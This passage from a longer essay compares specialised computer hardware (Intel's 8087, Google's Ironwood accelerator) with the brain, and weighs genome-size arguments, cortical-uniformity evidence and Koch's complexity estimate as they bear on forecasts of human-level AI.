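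Intel published approximate times for the 8087 and for a program that did the same operations on an 8086, both running at five million clock ticks a second. The last column below gives the ratio of the two times.

| Operation | 8087 (microseconds) | Software on an 8086 (microseconds) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store a number (single precision) | 18 | 1,200 | 67 times |
| Divide (single precision) | 39 | 3,200 | 82 times |
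| Multiply (single precision) | 19 | 1,600 | 84 times |
| Add | 17 | 1,600 | 94 times |
| Tangent | 90 | 13,000 | 144 times |
| Exponentiation | 100 | 17,100 | 171 times |
| Square root | 36 | 19,600 | 544 times |

The speed-up varies widely between operations. In software a square root takes six times as long as a division, but on the 8087 it is slightly faster than a division. Shirriff explains that the chip computes both by repeated shifting, adding and subtracting, with dedicated circuits running the loop. A program needs instructions for each of those steps and for counting them. Specialised hardware therefore changes the relative speeds of operations as well as making them all faster.

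The table probably overstates the 8087's speed advantage. The software in the comparison reproduced everything the 8087 did, including its extra precision and error handling. An earlier Intel program library multiplied two single-precision numbers in about 1,500 microseconds on an older, slower CPU, so a less exacting program on the 8086 would have narrowed the gap. But the comparison was fair for users who needed the 8087's accuracy.

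That program, the 8087 emulator, is the best evidence about what the chip contributed. According to Intel, the emulated chip operates in the same way as the real one "except for timing". Programmers could write and test software for the 8087 before they had one. OS/2 Museum's *Learn Something Old Every Day, Part XX* describes how this worked. The programmer's tools marked every floating-point instruction, and late in the program's preparation they could replace each one with a call to the emulator. Microsoft later refined the method. Its programs checked for an 8087 when they started, and if they found one, they changed each call back into the real instruction the first time they reached it. The same copy of a spreadsheet program could then run on a computer with or without the chip, and a user would notice only the difference in speed.

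Intel offered floating-point arithmetic as a program library in 1977, then on a circuit board that multiplied in about 100 microseconds, and then in a separate chip, the 8087. It built the floating-point unit into the CPU chip itself starting with the 80486 in 1989. The job stayed recognisably the same, and the division between units was a decision about cost and speed.

If hardware doubles in speed every 18 months, it takes about ten years to become a hundred times faster, so a specialised unit that provides a hundredfold gain can make a calculation practical a decade early. But this gain happens only once for each kind of calculation, and someone must already know which calculation to speed up.

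### Inside a recent AI accelerator

An accelerator is a chip or unit built to do one class of computation fast, and the 8087 was an early example. Google's Ironwood, introduced in 2025 for running and training neural networks, is a much more developed one, with several kinds of functional unit on or beside the processor.

| Unit | What it does | How it differs from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix unit | Multiplies large tables of numbers | A grid of identical multiply-and-add circuits |
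| Vector unit | Applies one operation to a long row of numbers | Many arithmetic circuits under one instruction |
| Scalar unit | Controls the other units and works out memory addresses | Handles single values, much like a small CPU |
| SparseCore | Collects scattered entries from very large tables | Built for irregular access to memory |
| High-bandwidth memory | Holds the network's weights and intermediate results | Stacks of memory chips with very wide connections |
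| Links to other chips | Pass data between accelerators that share a job | Communication circuits, with little arithmetic |

The matrix unit does most of the arithmetic. Each circuit in its grid multiplies an incoming number by a weight, adds the product to a running total and passes both to its neighbours. The chip can therefore fetch a number once and use it in a whole row of multiplications. Neural networks tolerate small arithmetic errors, so an accelerator can use 8-bit numbers, which have only 256 possible values, while the 8087 used 80-bit numbers. Numbers with fewer bits need smaller circuits, so the designer can fit more circuits on the chip.

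Ironwood supports the factual part of the reply better than a sound chip does, because its units are varied and bear directly on AI. It is also very repetitive. Copies of one simple circuit do most of the computing, and the other units are largely there to keep those copies supplied.

### Comparing parts of the same size

Allen and Greaves compared the brain's functional units with the computer's components. Sound, graphics and floating-point units are functional units too, and at that level both systems are heterogeneous. The contrast between neurons and transistors still holds at the level of components. The 8087 floating-point unit, for example, is distinctive as a unit but made from one basic kind of transistor.

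The reply refutes the premise that a computer's parts are nearly identical, but the forecast did not depend on that premise. Sound chips do not affect whether anyone can build human-level software without understanding the brain.

Counting units settles little until one knows how much there is to learn about each. A chip has perhaps a few dozen kinds, and Brodmann counted only about 52 regions in the cortex, so the totals don't clearly favour Allen and Greaves. Both totals also depend on how finely one divides: the 8087 counts as one unit in a computer, but as a dozen when Shirriff labels its parts. Some regions may also contain many different circuits, which Hallquist (2012) thinks likely in *neuroscience basics for lesswrongians*.

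A much larger difference is that engineers know what their units are for. Before Intel built the 8087, the numerical analyst William Kahan had worked with its designers on rules for accurate floating-point arithmetic, and a committee of engineers had proposed an industry standard that specified the result each operation should give. Designers could therefore test any circuit by comparing its output with the right answer, and the emulator's programmers could test their program the same way. When Shirriff worked out the chip's circuits from photographs forty years later, he also had Intel's patent and knew that a floating-point chip must shift, add and multiply. Neuroscientists have no such document for a region of the cortex, so they have to discover both what it computes and how.

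Software can replace a floating-point unit but not yet most brain regions, because nobody has specified precisely what those regions do, and more varied hardware would not supply that specification. This is where the ambitious version of the reply goes wrong. Engineers can add a circuit for any job that somebody has defined precisely, and in the cases above the definition came first. Intel sold floating-point arithmetic as software three years before it sold the 8087, and programmers were multiplying matrices long before anyone designed a matrix unit. The history of specialised chips shows that engineers are good at speeding up known procedures, but it is little guide to how long they will take to find unknown ones.

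The emulator also illustrates Turing's point that special circuits make a machine faster but do not increase the range of tasks it can do. A machine does not need varied hardware to do varied things, although the usual reply assumes that it does.

Speed can still matter a great deal in an argument from quantity, where computation replaces some of the design. An accelerator that makes training a hundred times cheaper lets computation replace more of it. The reply therefore supports forecasts based on that argument more than it helps in the debate about brain science, where people usually offer it.

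### Why brains and chips specialise

Brains and accelerators became specialised under different pressures, which limits what one can infer from their resemblance. A human brain runs on 10 to 20 watts, while a high-end graphics processor can draw 700 to 1,000. Firing spikes and maintaining neurons both use energy, so natural selection favours slow firing and sparse connections. The brain also has to fit inside a skull, where wiring takes up room that could hold more neurons. Grouping cells that exchange many signals keeps the connections short, which helps to explain why the brain has regions.

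Moving data is the main difficulty for the builders of a computing cluster, who can buy more electricity and put up another building. A conventional chip keeps its memory apart from its arithmetic circuits, so it has to fetch a neural network's weights from memory. To process one input, it does only one multiplication and one addition for each weight it fetches, and the fetching takes longer and uses more energy than the arithmetic.

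The Ironwood chip can perform about 4,600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers but can read only about 7.4 trillion bytes a second from its main memory, so it can do roughly 620 operations for each byte it reads. A one-byte weight requires two operations per input, a multiplication and an addition. The chip must therefore apply each weight to about 310 inputs before fetching the next one, or its arithmetic circuits will stand idle. Engineers arrange this by processing many examples together in a batch, which turns the work into multiplying one large matrix by another, a task well suited to matrix units.

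A brain's synapses store information in the same place where they help compute, so the brain has no separate memory to wait for. But it cannot collect 310 experiences and learn from them all at once. Its experiences arrive one after another, and each tends to resemble the last, whereas accelerators can mix their examples in any order and repeat them. The brain therefore needs some way to learn from a single stream without overwriting what it learned earlier.

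Brains and AI accelerators also waste different things. An accelerator's matrix unit multiplies every number in a table, including many that make no difference to the result, and researchers can often delete a large share of a trained network's weights with little loss of performance. The brain prunes unneeded connections early in life and leaves many neurons silent at any given moment. Accelerators compensate by doing a great deal of arithmetic, but they have little memory compared with the brain. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses needed one byte, storing them would take more than 500 Ironwood chips, which hold 192 billion bytes each.

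Given the constraints, it is a reasonable hypothesis that some of the differences between brains and neural networks come from running essentially the same algorithm on different hardware. Sparse wiring and large matrices, for example, could be two ways of doing the same job. But the need to learn from a single stream may have forced the brain into a different method of learning, in which case the hardware has shaped the algorithm too. The dispute about variety requires only Kokotajlo's more modest point that engineers with power to spare need not copy every resource-saving feature of the brain's design. Nobody has measured how much of the brain's intricacy comes from such features.

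### An early forecast of wide-vector hardware

More than a decade ago, a participant in an online discussion used this kind of reasoning to predict that machines with general intelligence would run on a mix of different processors. Most of the hardware would be something like a wide-vector processor, which applies one instruction to a long row of numbers. The rest would include circuits specialised for statistical inference, which means drawing conclusions from noisy data. The participant guessed that ordinary CPUs were about 10,000 times less efficient than hardware suited to the work.

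Another participant asked how anyone could know this when so little was known about the algorithms. The forecaster answered that it hardly mattered which algorithm was used, because every leading approach consisted of multiplying large matrices, perhaps followed by a simple operation on the results, and hardware does such repetitive work well. The sceptic also objected that designers who built an algorithm into a chip would have to make new chips whenever somebody improved the algorithm.

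The hardware forecast has held up well. Developers train today's language models on accelerators that devote most of their computing power to vectors and matrices, and use a smaller number of CPUs to direct them. The forecaster also called exact multiplication a waste of transistors for this kind of work, and designers have since moved to 8-bit numbers and smaller. The forecaster expected analogue circuits to bring another large gain, but they have not done so yet, and the leading accelerators are digital.

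The sceptic's objection was less serious than it looked, because chip designers did not have to choose a learning algorithm. They built circuits for matrix multiplication, which many algorithms use, and left the rest to software. Researchers have since changed their network designs repeatedly without waiting for a new kind of chip. Neither side of the exchange had quite described hardware that is specialised for one operation but can be used for many purposes.

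The prediction's success on this point should not count for too much, because it was about which machines would run general intelligence and gave no date. The evidence is also partly circular. Researchers prefer methods that run quickly on the chips they can buy, so an approach that needed irregular, sparse connections would have had less chance to be shown to work. The dominance of matrix arithmetic shows that it is one workable route, but the others remain largely unexplored.

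*BCIs and the ecosystem of modular minds* goes further and says that the hardware of brains and machines is converging on a highly parallel design for multiplying vectors by matrices, though with important differences. That is plausible for the arithmetic but much less so for the components, since accelerators still use two kinds of transistor and fetch most of their weights from separate memory. The essay also argues that machine learning has produced an artificial cortex but made little progress towards a subcortex, the structures beneath the cortex, and that most cognitive work probably does not require one. Those structures include the brain stem and hypothalamus, where neurons are most diverse. If the essay is right, much of the variety in the brain's components is in parts that engineers can leave out.

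## Hallquist against Yudkowsky, 2011 to 2012: is the brain's design simple or complicated?

In a June 2011 debate with Robin Hanson at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, Eliezer Yudkowsky used the brain's architecture to argue almost the opposite of what Allen and Greaves would argue a few months later. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, a small organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reproduces the transcript.

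Yudkowsky told the audience that the brain was "simply not a very complicated artifact" compared with Windows Vista, Microsoft's 2007 operating system. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of DNA. He took at least 90 per cent of that to be junk, and the roughly 30,000 genes in the rest have to build the whole body as well as the brain. The cortex has 52 major areas on each side, which differ in the local pattern of their cells, and he did not think this looked like a complicated plan. He was shocked that something so simple could be so powerful and so hard to understand.

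Chris Hallquist, a philosophy graduate who had studied some neuroscience, replied in July 2012 with *neuroscience basics for lesswrongians*. He argued that the brain has specialised regions, that each region probably has its own specialised wiring, and that the wiring in some regions is probably complex.

### Architecture and content

Yudkowsky and Hanson were debating how suddenly AI might arrive. Yudkowsky thought that a small team might find a few deep insights, write a program that could improve itself, and overtake the rest of the world. This is more plausible if the design of a mind is simple. He guessed that researchers still lacked about ten insights, each comparable to Judea Pearl's work on causality. He admitted that the number was an intuition, formed by reading an encyclopedia of cognitive science and judging how much it left unexplained.

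He also argued from the speed of evolution. He cited an estimate that natural selection can add only about one bit of information per generation. If parents have sixteen children and two survive to reproduce, selection can supply three bits. Yudkowsky put the split between the human and chimpanzee lines at five million years ago, which is 250,000 generations of 20 years. One bit per generation allows about 31,000 bytes of new design for the whole body, and three bits allow about 94,000. He concluded that human intelligence is a late, small addition to an old brain. A reader of Hallquist's post objected that chimpanzees may have lost abilities since the split, in which case the common ancestor was already cleverer than a modern chimpanzee.

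Hanson replied that the brain owes its power mainly to content, meaning the many things it knows and the routines and strategies it has collected. He compared it to New York. Someone could build a city in the desert with better streets and pipes, but few people would move there, because a city's value comes from its people and the many specific things they do. When Yudkowsky pointed to his own head and spoke of "this algorithm", Hanson answered that there were millions of algorithms in there. He attributed human success over chimpanzees to language and culture, which let people accumulate discoveries. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, a summary written that week, Hanson (2011) predicted that superintelligent machines would get their abilities mostly from content and computing resources, and only a little from general improvements in architecture.

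Hanson could be right about the brain's content and Yudkowsky about its design, because a short design can take in a vast amount of content if it learns well. People learn many of Hanson's millions of algorithms, such as long division, at school. The important question for a forecaster is how much of this content the engineers would have to put in by hand.

### One word in the transcript

Part of Hallquist's reply responds to a misquotation of Yudkowsky. Hallquist's own *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that the brain "probably involves 1,000 different deep, major, mathematical insights". In the published transcript, the same sentence begins "What we can't say about it", which reverses the meaning. The published wording is almost certainly correct, because in both versions Yudkowsky then guesses ten insights and rules out a thousand.

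Because of the error, Hallquist thought Yudkowsky was inferring that anything so simple and powerful must contain many deep insights. He answered with a thought experiment in which programmers try to fit most of Windows into much less space. They would reuse code and make single pieces do several jobs, but many of these tricks would not help anyone build a more powerful operating system. Some readers of Hallquist's post disagreed, because reusing code often makes a program more general. One mentioned a project that aimed to do the basic work of Windows, Office and a web browser in about 20,000 lines. Shrinking a program can have either effect, and natural selection does not favor compact designs that people can understand over those they can't. The thought experiment therefore also counts against Yudkowsky's actual guess of ten, since we can't tell from the length of a design how many ideas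 it takes to understand it.

Hallquist's other objection does not depend on the disputed word. He wrote that a small genome does not guarantee a simple brain, because the brain also develops from information in its environment. Whether this weakens Yudkowsky's argument depends on what the genome is supposed to limit.

### How much the genome can specify

Each position in a strand of DNA holds one of four chemical letters, which takes two bits to record. The human genome has about three billion positions, or base pairs, so it takes about six billion bits, or 750 million bytes. Windows Vista needed about 15 billion bytes of free disk space.

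Kurzweil had used this argument for years, with smaller numbers. Much of the genome is repetitive, so it can be compressed. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he put the useful information at 23 million bytes, less than Microsoft Word. By 2010 his figure was 50 million bytes. According to Gizmodo's *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, he assigned half of that to the brain and equated it with a million lines of code. This rough conversion allows 25 bytes per line, but source code also shrinks a good deal when compressed, so 25 million compressed bytes could hold several million lines.

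Hallquist's readers argued at length about junk DNA. Some biologists among them thought most of it probably helps control genes. Yudkowsky answered that large stretches have collected mutations at the rate expected if the mutations had no effect. Another reader described a stretch that zebrafish need for normal development and that has a human counterpart with the same function, although its sequence had changed almost as freely as junk. Some DNA matters only as a spacer, and a million-letter spacer adds about 20 bits to the design, enough to state its length, instead of two million. Even if none of the genome were junk, the total would be 750 million bytes. The dispute could change Yudkowsky's figure by a factor of ten, which is small compared with the gap between the genome and the adult brain.

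A list of every connection in a human brain would show how large that gap is. Identifying one of 86 billion neurons takes about 36 bits, so identifying the target of each of 100 trillion synapses would take about 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits, not counting the strength of each connection.

| What is being recorded | Calculation | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Human genome, uncompressed | 3 billion base pairs × 2 bits | 750 million |
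| Yudkowsky's limit for the whole body | At most 10% of the genome | 75 million |
| Kurzweil's compressed genome | His estimate of 2010 | 50 million |
| The brain's share, according to Kurzweil | Half of that | 25 million |
| List of synaptic targets | 100 trillion × 36 bits | 450 trillion |

The list is 600,000 times the size of the uncompressed genome. A better code would shorten it, because most connections are local, but could not shrink it to the size of the genome unless nearly all the wiring followed rules. The genome can therefore contain only rules for growing a brain, not a wiring diagram of the adult one, and chance or experience must determine whatever those rules leave open.

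Experience supplies the brain with plenty of information. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania estimated in 2006 that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. Over 20 years of 16-hour days, that comes to about 4 × 10¹⁵ bits, roughly the size of the list of synapses. The match is a coincidence, since most of those bits are redundant and the brain keeps few of them. But the total shows that learned content can easily exceed the information in the genome.

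The genome bound is therefore a limit on design information, the number of bits needed to specify the system before it learns anything. With n bits of DNA there are at most 2ⁿ possible genomes, so if everything else stays the same, evolution can choose between at most 2ⁿ designs. Written out in full, the limit has more terms:

**information in an adult brain ≤ genome + machinery that reads the genome + environment + chance**

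Hallquist was right that the environment belongs in this sum, but one of his readers pointed out why this does little to weaken a forecast. Anyone who had written a program that could develop human-level ability from a few years of video would already have solved the problem.

### Myers and the cells that read the genome

The biologist P. Z. Myers had made a stronger objection to Kurzweil in 2010. Myers argued that the genome contains molecular tools and conditional instructions that cells use in response to one another and their surroundings. A brain emerges from an enormous number of these interactions, and biologists understand only a tiny fraction of them. In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, Myers (2010) added that measuring the starting point of a process does not limit how complex the result can be. Nobody would count the transistors in an Intel processor and conclude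 that operating systems and computer games must be simple.

The Intel comparison supports Kurzweil more than Myers. Programmers wrote the games and added them from outside, so the games correspond to learned content. A full description of the processor does limit how complicated the processor can be. Myers also wrote that every pyramidal neuron, the most common excitatory cell in the cortex, is as individual as a snowflake, and that the genome does not specify the differences. But then the differences are not part of the inherited design. They come from chance or experience, and a programmer can produce random differences between artificial neurons with a single line of code.

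Interactions between cells are harder to dismiss. In a discussion under the later essay *Mechanisms too simple for humans to design*, one participant compared DNA to a seed in the computer game Minecraft, a short number from which the game generates a huge landscape, and suggested that DNA therefore did not limit the complexity of an organism. Another replied that generating a landscape creates a great deal of detail but no useful design. Someone who wants a particular arrangement that takes 100 bits to describe will have to try about 2¹⁰⁰ seeds to find it. Cells in an embryo can likewise build something very intricate by following inherited rules, but the process does not add choices that neither the genome nor the surroundings contained.

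DNA alone does not grow into a brain. It needs an egg cell to read it, with membranes and thousands of kinds of protein, and it needs the laws of chemistry to fold each new protein into shape. Yeast cells have much of the same machinery and the same chemistry, so neither is likely to explain intelligence. However, an instruction that is short in the genome, because chemistry carries out most of the steps, can be long in a program that has to reproduce the effect. Changing the language of a description changes its length by at most a fixed amount, but nobody knows how large that amount is here. It could be small if the important rules are about how synapses change, since programmers can state a learning rule without simulating any proteins.

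Kurzweil replied to Myers that he had never proposed to work out the brain from the genome. He had offered the calculation only to rebut people who thought a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code, and he had restricted it to the brain "prior to the brain's interaction with its environment". Skepticblog objected that no such brain exists, because the visual cortex needs visual stimulation to organise itself and the language areas need to hear language. This is true of development, and it makes design hard to separate from learning in a real infant, but it does not make the design larger. Any ordinary childhood provides the light and speech a brain needs, and an engineer can provide a machine with images and text.

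Kurzweil's argument therefore works for the purpose he gave it, but it does not support a date. A design of 25 million bytes is 200 million bits long, and a search through every string of that length would never finish. Myers complained that Kurzweil had no measure of how much researchers already knew, how much they still needed to know or how fast they were learning it, and a limit on the design's length does not supply any of these measures. One reader of Hallquist's transcript said that a megabyte containing 1,000 deep insights would be far harder to understand than a vast file of parts descriptions containing only ten.

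### The genomic bottleneck

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, draws a different conclusion from the same numbers. He calls the gap between the genome and the brain's wiring the genomic bottleneck. Nautilus' *Why AI Needs a Genome* reports his view that most animal behaviour is innate. Most fish learn little from their parents, and a fly can dodge a swatter without being taught. The rules in the genome must therefore be good enough to produce working circuits at birth, even though the genome is much too short to list the connections.

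Zador and three colleagues, Sergey Shuvaev, Divyansha Lachi and Alexei Koulakov, tested in 2024 whether this is possible in artificial neural networks. They gave each artificial neuron a short label, which stood for the genes active in a real neuron. A second, much smaller network, the "genome", took the labels of any two neurons and calculated the weight of the connection between them. The researchers trained the small network until the large one it generated could do its task. The small network had far fewer parameters than the large one, sometimes by several orders of magnitude, yet before any training of its own the large network could perform almost as well as a fully trained one.

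The experiment shows that a few rules can produce a large and useful set of weights, but those rules had to be found first, which took a lot of training. In animals, natural selection found the rules over hundreds of millions of years. If people had to write equivalent rules by hand, Zador's result would suggest a long wait. But if another round of automatic training can find them, the result is better evidence of how much computation is required than of how many insights are.

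### Specialised regions

Hallquist's evidence for specialisation came from standard neuroscience. Before operating on patients with epilepsy, surgeons sometimes stimulate the brain electrically to find the source of the seizures. Stimulating one place makes the patient feel a touch on the left foot, and stimulating another makes a muscle move. The layout is similar from patient to patient, which Hallquist took as evidence of innate structure.

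Injuries can also remove very specific abilities. Damage to the primary visual cortex leaves people blind even though their eyes are healthy. Damage to certain parts of the temporal lobe can leave them able to see an object but not recognise it. One such patient, described by the neurologist Oliver Sacks, called a glove a continuous surface with five pouches. A reader later added that Sacks had admitted inventing details of his cases, including this one, but other neurologists have described the same disorder. Hallquist concluded that a task may feel easy only because a specialised brain region is doing it.

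He then described three circuits that neuroscientists understand well. In the retina, a patch of light receptors excites a neuron while the surrounding patches inhibit it, so the neuron responds to contrast rather than light itself. In the primary visual cortex, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found neurons that respond to lines at a particular angle, probably because each takes input from a row of contrast detectors. The third circuit locates sounds using neurons that fire when signals from the two ears arrive together. The fibres from each ear differ in length, so each neuron responds to a different delay between the ears, and hence a different direction.

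These circuits show that wiring can perform a specific computation, but not that the cortex inherits many different designs. The retina and the first neurons to compare input from the two ears are outside the cortex. Even the angle detectors in the visual cortex might arise from a general learning process that receives signals from the eyes.

Hallquist recognised that learning accounts for some specialised neurons. In a study of patients with electrodes in their brains, one neuron responded to photographs and drawings of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name, but not to other people. Genes could not specify a response to a particular actress, so it must have been learned. But he argued that because such neurons occur in the medial temporal lobe and not everywhere, that region must have special wiring for this kind of learning.

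One reader of the post suggested another explanation, that a region might always take on the same job because of where its inputs and outputs run, even if its internal wiring were much the same as that of other regions. The reader noted that after brain damage in childhood, other regions often take over the lost functions. Reading is a good test because writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for evolution to have built a region for it. Yet nearly all literate people use the same small patch of the left hemisphere to recognise words. A consistent location is therefore weak evidence for an innate circuit. It may only reflect innate long-distance connections, which take far less information to specify.

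### Counting cell types

If the genome had to prepare many special circuits, one might expect it to produce many cell types. Since 2023 researchers have been able to count these types across whole brains. There were 3,313 subclusters in the human survey, and in a similar survey of the mouse, a team led by the Allen Institute sorted about four million cells into 5,322 clusters. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a wiring diagram of a female fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons of more than 8,400 types.

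| Animal | Cells | Types | Average cells per type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 neurons | 118 | About 3 |
| Fruit fly (brain) | About 140,000 neurons | About 8,400 | About 17 |
| Mouse (brain) | About 110 million | About 5,300 | About 20,000 |
| Human (brain) | About 170 billion | About 3,300 | About 50 million |

The exact numbers of types are not comparable, because researchers sorted the worm's and fly's neurons mainly by shape and connections, and the cells of mice and humans by which genes were active. The human survey also sampled a much smaller share of the brain. Still, no plausible correction would make the number of types grow in proportion to the number of cells. A human brain has about a million times as many cells as a fly's, but a similar number of types. It seems to have grown larger mainly by adding more copies of each type, as one would expect from the genome bound.

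The fly also shows that a small genome can specify a brain with thousands of different parts. Its genome is about a twentieth the size of the human one, yet many of its neuron types consist of a single pair, one neuron on each side, which researchers can recognise in one fly after another. When a second team mapped the whole central nervous system of a male fly in 2025, most of its cell types matched types in the female. The number of different parts is a problem for Yudkowsky's argument, because anyone who wanted to understand a fly's brain would have to study most of them individually.

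In both mice and humans, the cortex has fewer types of neuron than the hypothalamus and brain stem, though the mouse survey found that the cortical types differ more sharply from one another. A 2025 atlas of the developing mouse visual cortex found that cell types there keep diversifying after birth, including around the time the eyes open, so even a count of types may include some effects of experience.

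### Rewired ferrets

The best-known evidence for cortical uniformity, the hypothesis that the whole neocortex runs roughly one learning algorithm, comes from experiments on ferrets. Mriganka Sur's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wanted to know what would happen if the auditory cortex received signals from the eyes. In newborn ferrets, the researchers destroyed the usual targets of the fibres from the eyes and cut off sound signals to the relay station that feeds the auditory cortex. The fibres grew into this relay instead, and it sent visual signals to the auditory cortex as the animals grew up.

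In 2000 Jitendra Sharma, Alessandra Angelucci and Sur reported that neurons in the rewired auditory cortex responded to lines at particular angles, about as selectively as neurons in a normal visual cortex. Neurons that preferred similar angles lay together in patches, as they do in the visual cortex. But the patches were arranged in a less orderly way, and the sideways connections within the area were partway between the normal auditory and visual patterns.

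In the same year, Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur tested whether the animals could see with the rewired cortex. They rewired only one side of the brain and trained the ferrets to respond one way to sounds and another way to lights that the normal side could detect. When they then presented lights that only the rewired pathway could detect, the ferrets gave the response they had learned for lights, not the one for sounds. The ferrets could also distinguish striped patterns with the rewired pathway, but not stripes as fine as the normal pathway could resolve.

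This is strong evidence that input shapes much of a cortical area's function. It directly counters Hallquist's example of the angle detectors, because similar detectors formed in tissue that would normally have processed sound. But the results were not identical to normal vision, so the auditory cortex evidently had some properties of its own. The experiments also compared two primary sensory areas, which have similar structures to begin with. Nobody has shown that the auditory cortex could take over the work of Broca's area or the prefrontal cortex. Evidence from people extends the result a little. In people blind from birth or early childhood, the visual cortex becomes active while they read Braille, and disrupting it with magnetic pulses causes errors.

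The anatomy also partly supports this view. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the cortex repeats one basic circuit, and that areas differ mainly in what they are connected to. Most of the neocortex has six layers, with similar cell types and connections between layers. But the motor cortex has hardly any of the fourth layer, which receives much of the input in sensory areas, and in primates some areas have several times the neuron density of others. A 2016 map based on brain scans divided each side of the human cortex into 180 areas, more than three times Brodmann's number.

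Wiring diagrams have begun to show these similar circuits in detail. In the MICrONS project's piece of mouse visual cortex, excitatory neurons that responded to similar features of an image were more likely to connect than their positions alone would predict, both within areas and between them. A general learning process could produce this pattern, and the researchers found a similar one in an artificial network after training. Many inhibitory neurons, however, connected to particular types of excitatory cell rather than others nearby, which looks more like an inherited plan. All the tissue came from visual areas, so the data can't show whether distant parts of the cortex share an algorithm.

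### How much people would have to design

Jacob Cannell argued for a simple design in a 2015 essay, *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*. He favoured the hypothesis that the genome supplies a general learning algorithm, an initial architecture and a source of reward, and that nearly all the brain's specific abilities come from learning. The alternative he considered was that evolution built a separate mental module for each kind of task. If Cannell's hypothesis is right, engineers would have to design those three things and find enough computation and training data, but would not need to design anything resembling Broca's area.

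Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, has defended a more qualified version. He thinks that the cortex, the cerebellum and some related structures, which make up over 90 per cent of the brain by volume, learn from scratch, meaning that they start out with contents no more useful than random weights. In his view, the cortex runs roughly one algorithm, but its areas differ in settings such as how fast they learn and how many neurons each layer has, and the genome specifies the large-scale connections between them. He expects the hypothalamus and brain stem, however, to contain many purpose-built circuits, which supply drives and innate reactions and steer what the rest of the brain learns.

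The cell counts fit this account well. On Byrnes's view, an engineer would have to find the learning algorithm, choose the settings and write a substitute for the innate drives. The engineer could leave out the circuits for breathing, but those that produce social feelings may be harder to omit if people want the machine to behave well.

In 2014 Marcus, Marblestone and Dean proposed that there could be many basic operations, or building blocks, rather than a single algorithm. They noted that neuroscientists had searched for decades for a single circuit that explained the whole cortex without agreeing on one. The question was still open even for Dean, who in 2012, with his Google colleagues Greg Corrado and Jonathon Shlens, had given a qualified yes to three disputed hypotheses: that the mind consists of fairly independent modules, that the regular structure of the cortex implies a single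 algorithm, and that humans differ from other primates largely because this architecture scales up easily. The two papers are closer than they seem, because a repeated structure can be set up to do several jobs. But if Marcus and his colleagues were right, engineers might need to discover dozens of building blocks and learn how they fit together.

The genome bound is consistent with both views. If Kurzweil's 25 million bytes covered only the 180 areas on one side of the cortex, each area could have its own design of about 140,000 bytes, enough for a substantial program. The same space could instead hold one learning algorithm and thousands of small circuits for instincts. The ferret results and the cell counts are better evidence, and they support something close to Byrnes's position for the cortex, although areas could still differ in important ways. They do not support Hallquist's suspicion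 that each region needs its own complex wiring.

They also do not support a particular number of insights. Even if the brain's learning algorithm is simple, it may be harder to discover than others that engineers could use instead. By late 2026, the most capable language models had a design that repeated the same few operations, and they acquired their specialised parts in training, without anyone programming an equivalent of Broca's area.

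## Koch's complexity estimate and the microprocessor experiment: do identical parts make a system easy to understand?

Allen and Greaves expected the brain to stay mysterious partly because its parts vary so much. They gave the computer, with its identical transistors, as an example of something easier to understand. The neuroscientist Christof Koch calculated how quickly a system of varied parts becomes unmanageable. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording later studied a microprocessor as if it were a brain, to test whether identical parts make a system easy to understand.

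### Koch's calculation

Soon after becoming chief science officer of Allen's brain institute, Koch (2012) criticised predictions that computers would fully simulate a human brain within a decade and that scientists would then understand it. He argued in *Modular Biological Complexity*, a short article in Science, that such predictions do not account for how complex living systems are. Their "highly heterogeneous components", such as genes, proteins and cells, affect one another over distances from nanometres to metres and times from microseconds to years. Koch thought a complete understanding would require researchers to probe a large fraction of these interactions.

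The argument contrasts varied components with the atoms of an ideal gas. Those atoms are all alike, so a physicist who knows how two of them interact knows how any two do. When components differ, every combination might behave in its own way. According to Scientific American, Koch counted the combinations with Bell numbers. The Bell number of n is the number of ways to divide n distinct objects into groups. Three objects can form one group, a pair and a single object (in three ways), or three single objects, so the Bell number of 3 is 5. For ten objects it is 115,975. The sending side of a synapse contains about 1,000 proteins, and the Bell number of 1,000 has 1,928 digits.

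For the 2 million neurons of a visual cortex, Koch estimated that the work would take about 10 million years, even with technology that improves exponentially. This estimate can be reconstructed from the Bell number of 2 million, which has about 9.6 million digits. If researchers could check ten times as many combinations each year as the year before, they would gain one digit a year and finish in a little under 10 million years. At that rate, the proteins in the synapse would take about 1,900 years. If capacity only doubled every 18 months, a common version of Moore's law, the visual cortex would take about 48 million years. Starting with equipment a million times faster would save only six years at the tenfold rate.

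Koch's estimate is weak because it uses a Bell number, which includes every conceivable grouping of neurons, and most of those groupings correspond to nothing in the tissue. If each of the 2 million neurons sends output to about 1,000 others, there are some 2 billion connections to examine, only a few times more than the MICrONS project mapped in its piece of mouse cortex. Examining connections one at a time would miss some effects, because three neurons together can do something that no two of them do. But researchers do not have to test groupings of neurons that never influence one another.

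### How modules reduce the work

Koch himself conceded that engineers group the components of a circuit into modules and, once they know what each module does, only have to consider how the modules interact. This greatly reduces the number of interactions they have to study. For example, 12 components can be divided into three modules of four. The four components in each module form six pairs and 15 possible groupings, while the three modules form three pairs and five possible groupings.

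| System | Pairs to check | Groupings to check |
|---|---|---|
| 12 different components, no modules | 66 | 4,213,597 |
| Three different modules of four | 3 × 6 + 3 = 21 | 3 × 15 + 5 = 50 |
| Three identical modules of four | 6 + 3 = 9 | 15 + 5 = 20 |
| 12 interchangeable components, as in a gas | 1 | 77 |

Dividing the system into modules cuts the number of groupings by a factor of about 84,000. Making the modules identical cuts it by a further factor of 2.5. Identical components reduce the number enormously in the last row, where only the sizes of the groups matter, but that row applies only if the components are also interchangeable. Transistors in a chip are not interchangeable, because each has its own place in the wiring. Swapping the connections of two identical transistors would probably make the chip fail.

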